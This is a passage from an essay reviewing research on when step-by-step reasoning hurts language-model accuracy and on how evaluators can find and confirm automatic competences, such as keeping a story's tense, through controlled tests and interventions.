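People recognize a face less well after describing it in words. Liu and colleagues tested models on a version of this task, in which a model saw a generated face and had to find the same person among five images that all fitted the same description. All six models did worse when they reasoned step by step, though the drop was not statistically reliable for one of them, and two scored below chance with or without reasoning. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 51.2%. It also fell from 72% to 62% when the model only had to say whether two images showed the same person, so confusion about the order of the images can't fully explain the drop.

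Another task required sorting ten vehicles into two classes, with feedback after each guess. One feature, such as being made for cold climates, predicted the class of about eight vehicles in ten. Each vehicle also had a unique licence plate, and all the earlier answers stayed in the prompt, so after one pass the model only had to look up the plate. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes to get everything right without reasoning and 12.5 with it, out of a maximum of 15. With reasoning, it stayed at about eight correct vehicles, apparently because it kept looking for a general rule. When a strongly worded instruction told it to match licence plates, it did as well with reasoning as without, so it could use the plates while reasoning but used a worse method by default.

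The human pattern did not carry over to the other three tasks:

- People get worse at spotting a contradiction after trying to explain how both statements could be true. GPT-4o improved from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of such statements, although Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus got slightly worse.
- People judge how far they can tilt a glass of water better by imagining the movement than by reasoning in words. Models showed no significant difference, but with only 100 problems, the experiment could have missed a small one.
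- People choose worse apartments when they deliberate over a long list of features, probably because they can't remember them all. A model has the whole list in its prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 81% to 95% when one apartment was clearly best.

Liu and colleagues attribute these mismatches to differences between people and models, such as memory and familiarity with formal logic. These explanations are plausible, but they proposed some of them after seeing mixed results, and they acknowledge that their changes to the tasks might have removed the effect.

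They also compared their 50 results with 100,000 random samples from Sprague and colleagues' data, and none of the samples had as large an average drop. This comparison overstates the certainty, because the 50 results come from only six tasks and are not independent. Still, using human psychology to choose tasks seems to be a better way to find such failures than choosing tasks at random.

### Finding a rule in examples

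Sprague and colleagues found the largest gains on symbolic tasks, but Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, found large losses on some of them. They tested 16 models on nine datasets in which the model is given a few example inputs and outputs and must produce the output for a new input. The examples included grids of symbols, lists of numbers and sentences in invented languages. Answering directly beat a chain of thought by 5.1 percentage points on average. On the small grid puzzles in MiniARC, chain of thought lowered accuracy from 17.1% to 10.4%. On the two datasets where the researchers could vary the number of examples, the gap grew as they added more.

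The two studies are compatible because these puzzles don't state the rule. When Zheng and colleagues supplied the correct rule, models applied it more often than they had found it themselves. Written reasoning may therefore help a model follow a known procedure but hurt its performance when it first has to guess the procedure.

Models sometimes guessed the wrong rule but still gave the correct answer. In one puzzle, the rule was to keep everything after the first 0. Given the list 18, 91, 89, 21, 0, 53, 40, 93, Llama 3.1 405B described a complicated rule about numbers that follow larger ones. The program it wrote for this rule would have returned 89, 21, 53, 40, but the model gave the correct answer, 53, 40, 93.

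Zheng and colleagues take such cases as evidence that an implicit process, similar to direct answering, supplies many of the correct answers. Among correct answers to the number puzzles, cases where the stated rule was wrong but direct answering succeeded were 7.5 times as common as cases where the rule was right but direct answering failed. This supports their view, but success in a separate run doesn't prove that the same process produced the answer in the run with reasoning.

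A chain of thought puts several hundred tokens between the examples and the answer, which might lower accuracy whatever the tokens are. In their best controls, the researchers tested this by having models recite Shakespeare sonnets or count down from a number before answering. Accuracy generally fell as the recitation got longer, so distance alone lowers accuracy. But on two of the datasets, models did better after reciting irrelevant text than after reasoning, even when the irrelevant text was longer, so the content of the reasoning must have done some harm too.

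They also moved the model's reasoning in front of the examples, after removing any final answer from it. Accuracy improved substantially but stayed below that of direct answering. Together, these results suggest that neither distance nor bad reasoning alone explains the whole drop.

### Easy questions and distracting ones

Reasoning models write long answers even to trivial questions. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models*, built S1-Bench, a set of 422 easy questions in English and Chinese. They kept a question only if four small models without a reasoning mode each answered it correctly in all 30 attempts. They tested 28 reasoning models, whose answers were on average 13.8 times as long as the small models'.

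Most of the larger models scored above 99%, but some small ones did much worse, such as Nemotron 8B (79.8%) and s1.1 7B (88.6%). Much of this loss comes from the format, so the scores are weaker evidence than they appear that reasoning destroys simple skills. A response counted as wrong if the model did not properly end its reasoning and give an answer. This happened in 15.7% of Nemotron 8B's responses and 11.0% of s1.1 7B's. When s1.1 7B did give a usable answer, it was right more than 99% of the time.

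The selection of questions also makes a drop in accuracy likely. Other models had already answered every question perfectly without reasoning, so a reasoning model could only match them or do worse. The Qwen3 models allow a fairer comparison, since users can switch their reasoning on and off. With reasoning, Qwen3 8B stayed at practically 100% accuracy on these easy questions but wasted computation, writing about 658 tokens per answer instead of 91.

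In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) made trivial questions look difficult by adding irrelevant information. A prompt might say that you have an apple and an orange, add irrelevant statements about probability, and ask how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with its reasoning switched off, but as the researchers raised its reasoning budget, its accuracy fell to 85–90% with the probability statements and to about 80% with irrelevant Python code. OpenAI's o3 was less affected by the probability statements and improved with more reasoning when the distraction was code, but it has no mode without reasoning for comparison.

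Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Without reasoning, Opus 4 relied mostly on hours of study, the best predictor in the data (a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades). With more reasoning, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Giving it examples of other students with their grades largely prevented this. Opus 4's immediate guesses therefore reflected a sensible expectation, which it abandoned when it reasoned for longer.

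Gema and colleagues also let models decide how long to reason. They sampled five responses to each question and ranked them by length. Longer responses were often less accurate, especially on logic puzzles. But a model probably writes more when it is stuck, so the extra length may be a result of the difficulty rather than the cause of the errors. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a study in which incorrect responses used 225% more tokens. The experiments with a set budget are better evidence because the researchers changed the budget themselves. Their results on the logic puzzles were less consistent. Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and then recovered, while most of o3's changes were within the margin of error.

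Trained habits explain part of the problem. Some test questions resembled famous paradoxes. One mentioned the chance of two people in a room sharing a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Models often recognized the birthday paradox and started on its complicated solution. Adding irrelevant sentences tended to raise accuracy, most clearly for o3, presumably because they made the paradox harder to recognize. If irrelevant text only overloaded the models, accuracy should have fallen.

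Longer reasoning did not lower accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks. The drops occurred on questions designed to mislead, so they don't show that reasoning harms easy arithmetic in general.

### Separating the explanations

Even when the same model does worse with reasoning on than off, the drop does not necessarily reveal an automatic competence. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which a model with reasoning on tried to do a calculation in its reasoning and gave a confident wrong answer. With reasoning off, the same model sent the problem to a program and got it right. The program did the calculation, so the model could score better without being able to do it itself.

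Reasoning can also fail because small errors accumulate over many steps. *The Deterministic Horizon* instead attributes the failure to a limit on how much earlier information a model can attend to. Either could explain why very long reasoning does worse than shorter reasoning, even if no special process produces the immediate answer.

Evaluations of step-by-step reasoning also need to control for the answer format. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) gave a small Qwen 2.5 model ready-made reasoning for 150 common-sense questions. The model answered 82% correctly when the reasoning was sound, but only 10% when the reasoning ended in a conflicting answer. Corrupting the second-to-last step made no difference (83%), so the model was apparently copying the answer it had just read. A model whose own reasoning ends in a mistake may likewise repeat it, even if it would have answered correctly without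 reasoning. However, this model got only 9% right from the question alone, so it had very little knowledge for the reasoning to override.

Answer options can also cause problems. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that, on questions about what other people believe or want, reasoning models often started from one of the options and looked for a justification. Making them work out an answer before matching it to the options reduced this, and limiting the length of their reasoning also helped. Hou (2026), in *S1CogBench*, found that even the ranking of models built for fast decisions depended partly on how the researchers extracted the models' choices.

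An evaluator who finds a drop should therefore first check for responses that lack a usable answer. In Liu and colleagues' apartment task, Llama 3.1 70B fell from 43% to 20% on the easiest choices, largely because it often reasoned without ever choosing an apartment. If the drop remains, irrelevant text of the same length can show how much of it comes from distance, and rewording a familiar-looking question can reveal a trained habit. Suggesting a better method tests whether the model could have reasoned its way to the answer. This worked for the licence plates, but the hint about letter pairs recovered only a little of GPT-4o's loss on the artificial grammar, which makes the grammar task the better candidate for a competence that written reasoning can't easily reproduce.

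Interrupting the reasoning at several points to ask for an answer would also help. Zhang and colleagues found responses in which a model mentioned the correct answer and then rejected it after further reasoning. Frequent interruptions would show whether this is typical or whether the model never comes close to the correct answer once it starts writing.

### Do newer models still do this?

Results from 2026 suggest that reasoning still has mixed effects. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, reports that extended reasoning helped with questions about what a speaker really means, where the model has to reconsider a literal reading. Extended reasoning hurt performance on some questions about simple physics and on trick questions about wording, where the first answer was sometimes right. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* describes a common pattern in which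 accuracy rises as reasoning gets longer, then declines after a certain point.

These findings come from different tasks than Liu and colleagues used, so they don't show whether a current model would still lose 23 points on artificial grammars. The 2024 results are a reason for caution, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better on the grammars with reasoning while most other models did worse. A direct replication would be easy with any recent model whose reasoning can be switched off.

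Weakening an automatic response can also improve a model's behavior. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the idea that tests of implicit bias may draw on the same kind of statistical learning as artificial grammars. If so, reasoning could make a model worse at grammars and less biased for related reasons. An evaluator who tests a model only with reasoning on could then miss a bias that reappears when a company turns reasoning off to save money.

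Training can also change how much a model depends on written reasoning. In *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025), a model's reasoning grew longer as it learned a task and then became shorter. After training, the model performed just as well when the researchers removed the reasoning. This is evidence that a model can start out using written steps for some skills and later work without them, much as practice made search automatic for Shiffrin and Schneider's participants.

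## How can an evaluator find and confirm a competence that nobody has tested?

In most of these studies, the researchers already had a skill in mind and looked for a way to measure it. Finding a competence that nobody has thought of requires a search. Anything the search finds then needs a separate test, because anyone who looks through enough results will find some that only look like skills.

### Searching a model's own probabilities

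Hongler and Emil (2025), in *Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models*, propose searching the gap between a model's explicit and implicit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is what the model usually answers correctly when asked, such as how many legs an ant has. Implicit knowledge is everything that one could compute from the probabilities the model assigns to texts. For example, they say that no current model can state the probability it assigns to the sentence "what is your name", although a short program with access to the model could calculate it.

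Implicit knowledge in this sense is much broader than automatic competence. If a model can recognize legal chess moves, its implicit knowledge includes perfect chess, because a search through the legal moves would find perfect play, even though no computer could finish that search. The distinction helps an evaluator decide where to look, but much implicit knowledge would take more computation to derive than a model does in a forward pass.

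Hongler and Emil turn the gap into games. Players write short texts, and a judge model, typically a base model, supplies the scores. The basic quantity is

xent(s | t) = −log P(s | t),

where P(s | t) is the probability that the judge gives to text s after text t. It is large when s surprises the judge. Rewards are sums and differences of such quantities, and many games use the difference

xed(s | t) = xent(s) − xent(s | t),

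which measures how much t helps the judge to predict s.

In one game, the player sees a story s and writes a hint t of at most ten tokens that has no words in common with it. The reward is xed(s | t). Here is an invented example with invented numbers:

> The keeper climbed the stairs every night to light the lamp. One evening the oil ran out, and he burned his own furniture so that the ships could find the harbour.

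Suppose this story has an xent of 120 on its own. The hint "Sad tale about work" lowers it to 117, so the player earns 3 points. The hint "Lighthouse man sacrifices chairs saving sailors" lowers it from 120 to 100, so the player earns 20 points. That hint makes the story e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as probable. The game bans shared words because players of a simpler version can win by repeating rare words from the story.

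The player in this game follows instructions and may reason in writing first, so playing well is not an automatic competence. The game becomes relevant when the same model is both player and judge. If a good hint greatly improves the model's predictions, but the model can't pick that hint out of a list of five, its predictions respond to the gist of the story in a way that it can't report. Offering a list is fairer than asking the model to write a hint, because there are so many possible ten-token texts that a poor hint might only reflect a poor search.

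Some of the gap will always remain. In another game, White writes 1,000 tokens, Black responds with 50, and White's reward is higher the less probable the judge finds White's text after reading Black's. Suppose White could work out the best possible text from the rules alone. Black could then submit the rules, which take fewer than 50 tokens, and the judge would find White's text easy to predict. So White can't play perfectly, even though the judge's probabilities determine a perfect text.

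For skills without a name, another of Hongler and Emil's ideas seems more promising. They suggest giving the same text to a model with a long memory and one with a short memory, then looking for the places where the short-memory model predicts the text less well. In wrapped text, a model given only the last five words can't work out the line width, so it should do much worse at line breaks. An evaluator who ranked the tokens of a large collection by this difference could find line breaking without having thought of it. Michaud and colleagues' clusters, which included line breaking, also came from a model's predictions instead of a list of proposed skills. These methods only find places in texts, so someone still has to work out what those places have in common.

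### Letting one model test another

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) uses one model, the scientist, to invent tasks for another, the subject. The same model can play both roles. In each round, the scientist sees some of the earlier tasks and writes a new family of tasks as a program, with instructions, several examples and a way to score the answers. It checks how easily the subject solves them and adjusts the difficulty. The scientist then compares the new family with the most similar earlier ones and keeps it only if it judges the family "interestingly new". The subject attempts the remaining tasks several times, using a chain of thought. The method records consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a weakness.

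With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks for about ten cents each. GPT-4o solved a new logic riddle with 17 clues. But when asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalize them and replace "dog" with "cat", it left "Dog" in place. Human reviewers considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. They mostly agreed with the automatic scores, which were slightly too generous and less reliable for very difficult tasks.

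About a fifth of the scientist's proposals were still new when the search ended. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-4o as the scientist, the same number of rounds produced 2,873 tasks, including more abstract and unusual ones. The results therefore depend heavily on which model proposes the tasks, and Lu and colleagues recommend using several models.

Using several scientist models would still miss most automatic competences. Every task comes with instructions, so the search tests what a model does when asked. The subject reasons in writing, so its successes don't meet even the no-writing criterion. The scores depend only on the text that the subject produces, and a scientist can only propose tests for skills that it can describe. A line-breaking task would also have to pass the filter for interesting tasks. These models date from 2024, and a current scientist would probably propose more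 tasks, but the design would still exclude the same competences.

Parts of the design are easy to change. The scientist could write pairs of documents that differ in one regularity, such as line width or rhyme scheme, and the program could compare the subject's next-token probabilities on the two documents. The subject would then receive no instructions and write nothing. The scientist would still have to think of the regularity, but could get ideas from the places where a forgetful model does badly.

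### An invented test of tense

Suppose the search suggests that a model keeps track of a story's tense. An evaluator collects 200 passages and presents each one twice, once for the model to continue and once with a request to name the tense. These results are invented:

| | Names the tense correctly | Names it wrongly | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continues in the right tense | 114 | 70 | 184 |
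| Continues in the wrong tense | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Total | 122 | 78 | 200 |

The model scores 92% when it continues the passages and 61% when it names the tense. Since both scores come from the same passages, the evaluator should compare them passage by passage. Those on which the model succeeded at both tasks, or failed at both, can't show which task it does better. That leaves 78 passages. If neither task had an advantage, about 39 of them would go each way, and McNemar's test measures how far the actual split departs from that:

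χ² = (70 − 8)² / (70 + 8) = 3,844 / 78 ≈ 49.

Chance alone would push this statistic above 3.84 only one time in twenty, and to 49 about twice in a trillion.

A small McNemar statistic does not prove that two tasks are interchangeable. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5-mini 1,800 problems in two equivalent wordings. The model answered 278 problems correctly only in the original wording and 314 only in the other. The two accuracies differ by just two points, and the statistic is 36² / 592, or about 2.2, which is not significant. Yet for nearly a third of the problems, whether the model was right depended on the wording. Evaluators should therefore report, along with the test, how many problems the model got right in both wordings, only the first, only the second, and neither.

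In the tense example, the difference between the scores is certainly not due to chance, but it could have uninteresting causes. Suppose 170 of the 200 passages are in the past tense. A model that wrote every story in the past tense, whatever it had read, would score 85% on continuation. If this baseline counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1, the model's 92% becomes (0.92 − 0.85) / 0.15, or 0.47. If the naming task offers three tenses, guessing gives 33%, and the model's 61% becomes 0.42 on the same scale, so most of the 31-point gap disappears.

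The tasks also differ in difficulty. Naming a tense requires knowing grammatical terms, and the question can be ambiguous because a past-tense story may contain present-tense dialogue. Finally, a simple program that counts past-tense and present-tense verbs and picks the more common tense might also get 184 passages right without following the story.

### What to check, and in what order

An evaluator can begin with the cheapest checks, since a gap that disappears early saves the cost of the later ones.

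The evaluator should first **match the difficulty** of the continuation and naming tasks. Half the passages should be in the past tense and half in the present. For continuation, she can compare the probabilities of "walked" and "walks" at a point where the story needs one or the other. For naming, she can compare "past" and "present" as answers. Guessing then gives 50% on both tasks. She should also ask the model to name the tense of single sentences such as "She walked home". If it gets those wrong, it has trouble with the terms or the question, and its score on stories is weak evidence of what it can report.

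Next, the evaluator runs the verb-counting program on the same passages as a **surface-cue baseline**. If it scores as well as the model, the model may be counting verbs or doing something better, and these passages can't show which. She then needs passages in which the count points to the wrong tense, such as a past-tense story that consists mostly of present-tense dialogue. The program will continue the story in the present tense. If the model continues with "she said", it must be using more than the count. The dialogue serves the same purpose as an attractor in a test of verb agreement.

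**New material** guards against memorized passages and against a test that works only on the examples used to design it. The evaluator can use stories published after the model's training data ended, in genres she has not yet tried. Invented verbs are a stricter option, but the results can be hard to interpret. Jiang and Zhai found that Qwen3.5-27B handled invented comparative words about as well as real ones. It did far worse with invented words for directions. Its accuracy on reworded problems was 54.6%, close to guessing, even though the prompt explained how the words related to each other. A model may fail on an invented word because it has not learned the word, even if it has the skill.

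Both measures also need **equal training**. During training, a base model has continued an enormous number of stories but named the tense of very few. The evaluator can't undo that, but she can provide the same 500 labelled passages for both tasks. If she reads the tense with a probe, the model should receive as many examples as the probe does, which it did not in Choo and colleagues' study of user requests. The probe also needs its own controls for memorization.

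The evaluator then has to test both measures on something different from the training examples. Jiang and Zhai trained Qwen3.5-9B to judge the order of people or things, and it scored 100% on the kinds of relation used in training. For "in front of" and "behind", which they had left out of training, its answers to two equivalent wordings agreed 56.6% to 58.3% of the time, compared with 57.3% before training. An evaluator who saw only the 100% score would have been badly misled.

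The last step is a **causal intervention**. The evaluator alters or removes the model's representation of tense and checks whether this changes the tense of the story's continuation or the tense the model names when asked. If a swap in the J-space changes the model's answer from "past" to "present" but the story continues in the past tense, then keeping the tense is automatic by the independence criterion.

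An evaluator should also measure more than one effect on each task, because a change to the model can improve one and worsen another. When Jiang and Zhai removed selected attention heads (the components that bring in information from other tokens) from Qwen3-8B, its answers to two wordings of the same question agreed 93% of the time, up from 81%. But its accuracy fell from 64.5% to 59.0% on the original wording and from 59.5% to 52.0% on the other.

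### Contrast sets and families of variants

In 2020, Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets as a systematic way to build test items that show whether a model's behaviour changes where it should. Someone who knows the task well makes small changes to an existing item, usually so that the right answer changes too. For example, "Maria locked the shop and walked to the station" becomes "Maria locks the shop and walks to the station", and the continuation should switch to the present tense. A model that writes every story in the past tense passes the original and fails the altered version.

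Jiang and Zhai's competence-based evaluation tests whether a model still answers correctly when a problem is changed in ways that should make no difference. An evaluator specifies a rule, writes a program that generates problems of any size governed by that rule, and presents each problem in several equivalent forms. The model counts as competent on a problem only if it answers every form correctly. To count as competent at the whole family of problems, it would have to do this at every size.

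They tried this with people standing in a line. The prompt gives the position of each neighbouring pair, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and asks whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. The second version rewrites some of these sentences the other way round ("Bob is behind Amy") and shuffles their order. These are GPT-4.1's results without written reasoning:

| People in the line | Both versions right | One right | Both wrong | Mean accuracy |
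| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 97.0% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| 1,024 | 56.8% | 32.7% | 10.5% | 73.1% |

Mean accuracy is the share with both right plus half the share with one right, so it doesn't show how often the wording decided the outcome. Vocabulary also mattered. When "left" and "right" replaced "in front of" and "behind", GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original version, averaged over all sizes, fell from 93.1% to 70.9%. It answered "yes" to 78% of these questions, although "yes" was correct for half.

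Written reasoning helped a lot. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 got more than 99% right on both versions for lines of up to 1,024 people. With 2,048 people, it scored 94% on the original and 65% on the rewritten version. The researchers also presented these longer problems differently, so length may not be the only cause of the drop.

A model can solve these problems without following the chain, because the person at the front of the line appears in only one sentence, which puts her in front of someone. Jiang and Zhai point out this shortcut and treat their condition as necessary for competence but not as proof of it. No finite set of problems could establish that a model would succeed at every size.

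The condition is also probably unnecessary. People who understand "in front of" would still make mistakes with a thousand names. Under Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance, which Jiang and Zhai adopt, such mistakes don't show that people lack the competence. An evaluator can more reasonably credit a model with a competence over a stated range, such as lines of up to 128 people in two wordings. Jiang and Zhai's results support this approach because they show where performance begins to fail.

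Requiring success on every variant also turns occasional slips into failures. If a model continues 92% of passages correctly and its errors are independent, it would get all four variants of a passage right only 72% of the time (0.92⁴). With ten variants, that would fall to 43%. Evaluators who use this standard should report the number of variants and compare the result with what random slips would produce.

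An evaluator needs both kinds of change for the tense test. A model that always writes in the past tense would pass any rewording of a past-tense story, because the right tense never changes. A model that counts verbs would pass the Maria example, because all the verbs change together. Changing the tense of the narration while keeping the dialogue in the present would expose both models.

### When does a signal count as a competence?

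In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) examine what people mean when they say that a model can do something. Their answer, in its simplest form, is that the model would reliably succeed if it "tried". They reject benchmark scores as a definition, partly because most capabilities have no benchmark.

They use the example of Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries, to explain what the definition has to achieve. One correct verdict could be luck, and a mistake in a badly lit room doesn't show that he lacks the skill. He might be right every time without having the skill, because he remembers these particular vases, or because he labels worn vases as forgeries and the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. Similarly, a model that follows an instruction to answer "57" to everything will give the right sum for 23 + 34 without adding.

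Real models can succeed in this way too. Harding and Sharadin cite work by McCoy and colleagues on BERT, a language model from 2018 that did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. It relied largely on three simple rules, such as answering yes if the sentences shared enough words. It did worse on examples where the rules gave wrong answers.

Harding and Sharadin would say that Kevin could detect forgeries if his rule of thumb worked for all vases. By the same reasoning, a model that counted verbs would be able to keep the tense if counting worked for every story, but the passages full of dialogue show that it doesn't.

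The meaning of "trying" is less clear for a skill that a model uses without being asked. An evaluator who gives a model an arithmetic question can ask how well it would do under conditions that suit it, but a model keeps a story in the past tense without being given that task. The evaluator could add an instruction to do so, but this changes the test, and extra deliberation can make performance worse, as it did for GPT-4o on artificial grammars. If trying meant deliberating, then under the definition a model could count as lacking a skill that it shows whenever it answers immediately.

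The definition no longer separates competence from performance if we assume that a language model is always trying to predict the next token, and that keeping the tense is part of this, because every failure then counts as inability. The assumption suits base models fairly well, but for Gemma 4 it would mean that the whole drop in string-probability accuracy after post-training is lost competence, even though the chat format may explain part of it.

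The condition "if the text called for it" suits automatic competences better than "if it tried". For example, a model can keep the tense consistent if it reliably does so wherever the tense matters for what comes next and nothing else in the prompt interferes. This keeps the useful part of Harding and Sharadin's idea, that a failure under unsuitable conditions need not count. It also fits ordinary usage. One of the examples they quote is that the human visual system can identify an object's colour under different lighting, which it does without trying.

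Reliable success doesn't show how a model does a task. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) addresses this with the philosopher Martin Davies's notion of tacit knowledge, which lies between merely conforming to a rule and representing it explicitly. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly may conform both to the rule that cats have pointed ears and to the rule that cats have slit pupils. A picture of a dog with pointed ears would distinguish the two rules, because only the first would classify the dog as a cat. In a real case, an image model identified horses by a watermark that appeared on every horse picture in its training data.

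A programmer could look up an explicit rule, for instance in a database. Tacit knowledge of a rule requires a structure inside the network that corresponds to the rule and guides behaviour, but finding that structure takes a good deal of interpretation. Because the structure guides behaviour, claims about tacit knowledge predict what interventions will do. Budding discusses an experiment in which Meng and colleagues altered a model's internals so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The model then also wrote that people walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. If the edit had changed only the sentence placing the tower in Berlin, the experiment would have been much weaker evidence that the researchers had found the model's knowledge of the tower's location.

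Davies denied that neural networks could have tacit knowledge. Budding argues that language models can, and that there is convincing but preliminary evidence that some do. In *ChatGPT knows a lot, but does it have real knowledge?*, an article in Cursor, the magazine of Eindhoven University of Technology, she acknowledges that tacit knowledge is a limited form of knowledge. She also says that one could write a dissertation on how to make sure that an effect comes from the intervention.

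The two accounts support different claims about the tense test. If the model keeps the tense in new stories, reworded stories and stories full of misleading dialogue, the evaluator can say that it is able to keep the tense within the range she tested, even without examining its hidden states. To say that the model tacitly knows a story's tense, she would have to change an internal representation and find that the tense of the later verbs changes with it. Ideally, "the next day" would also change to "tomorrow".
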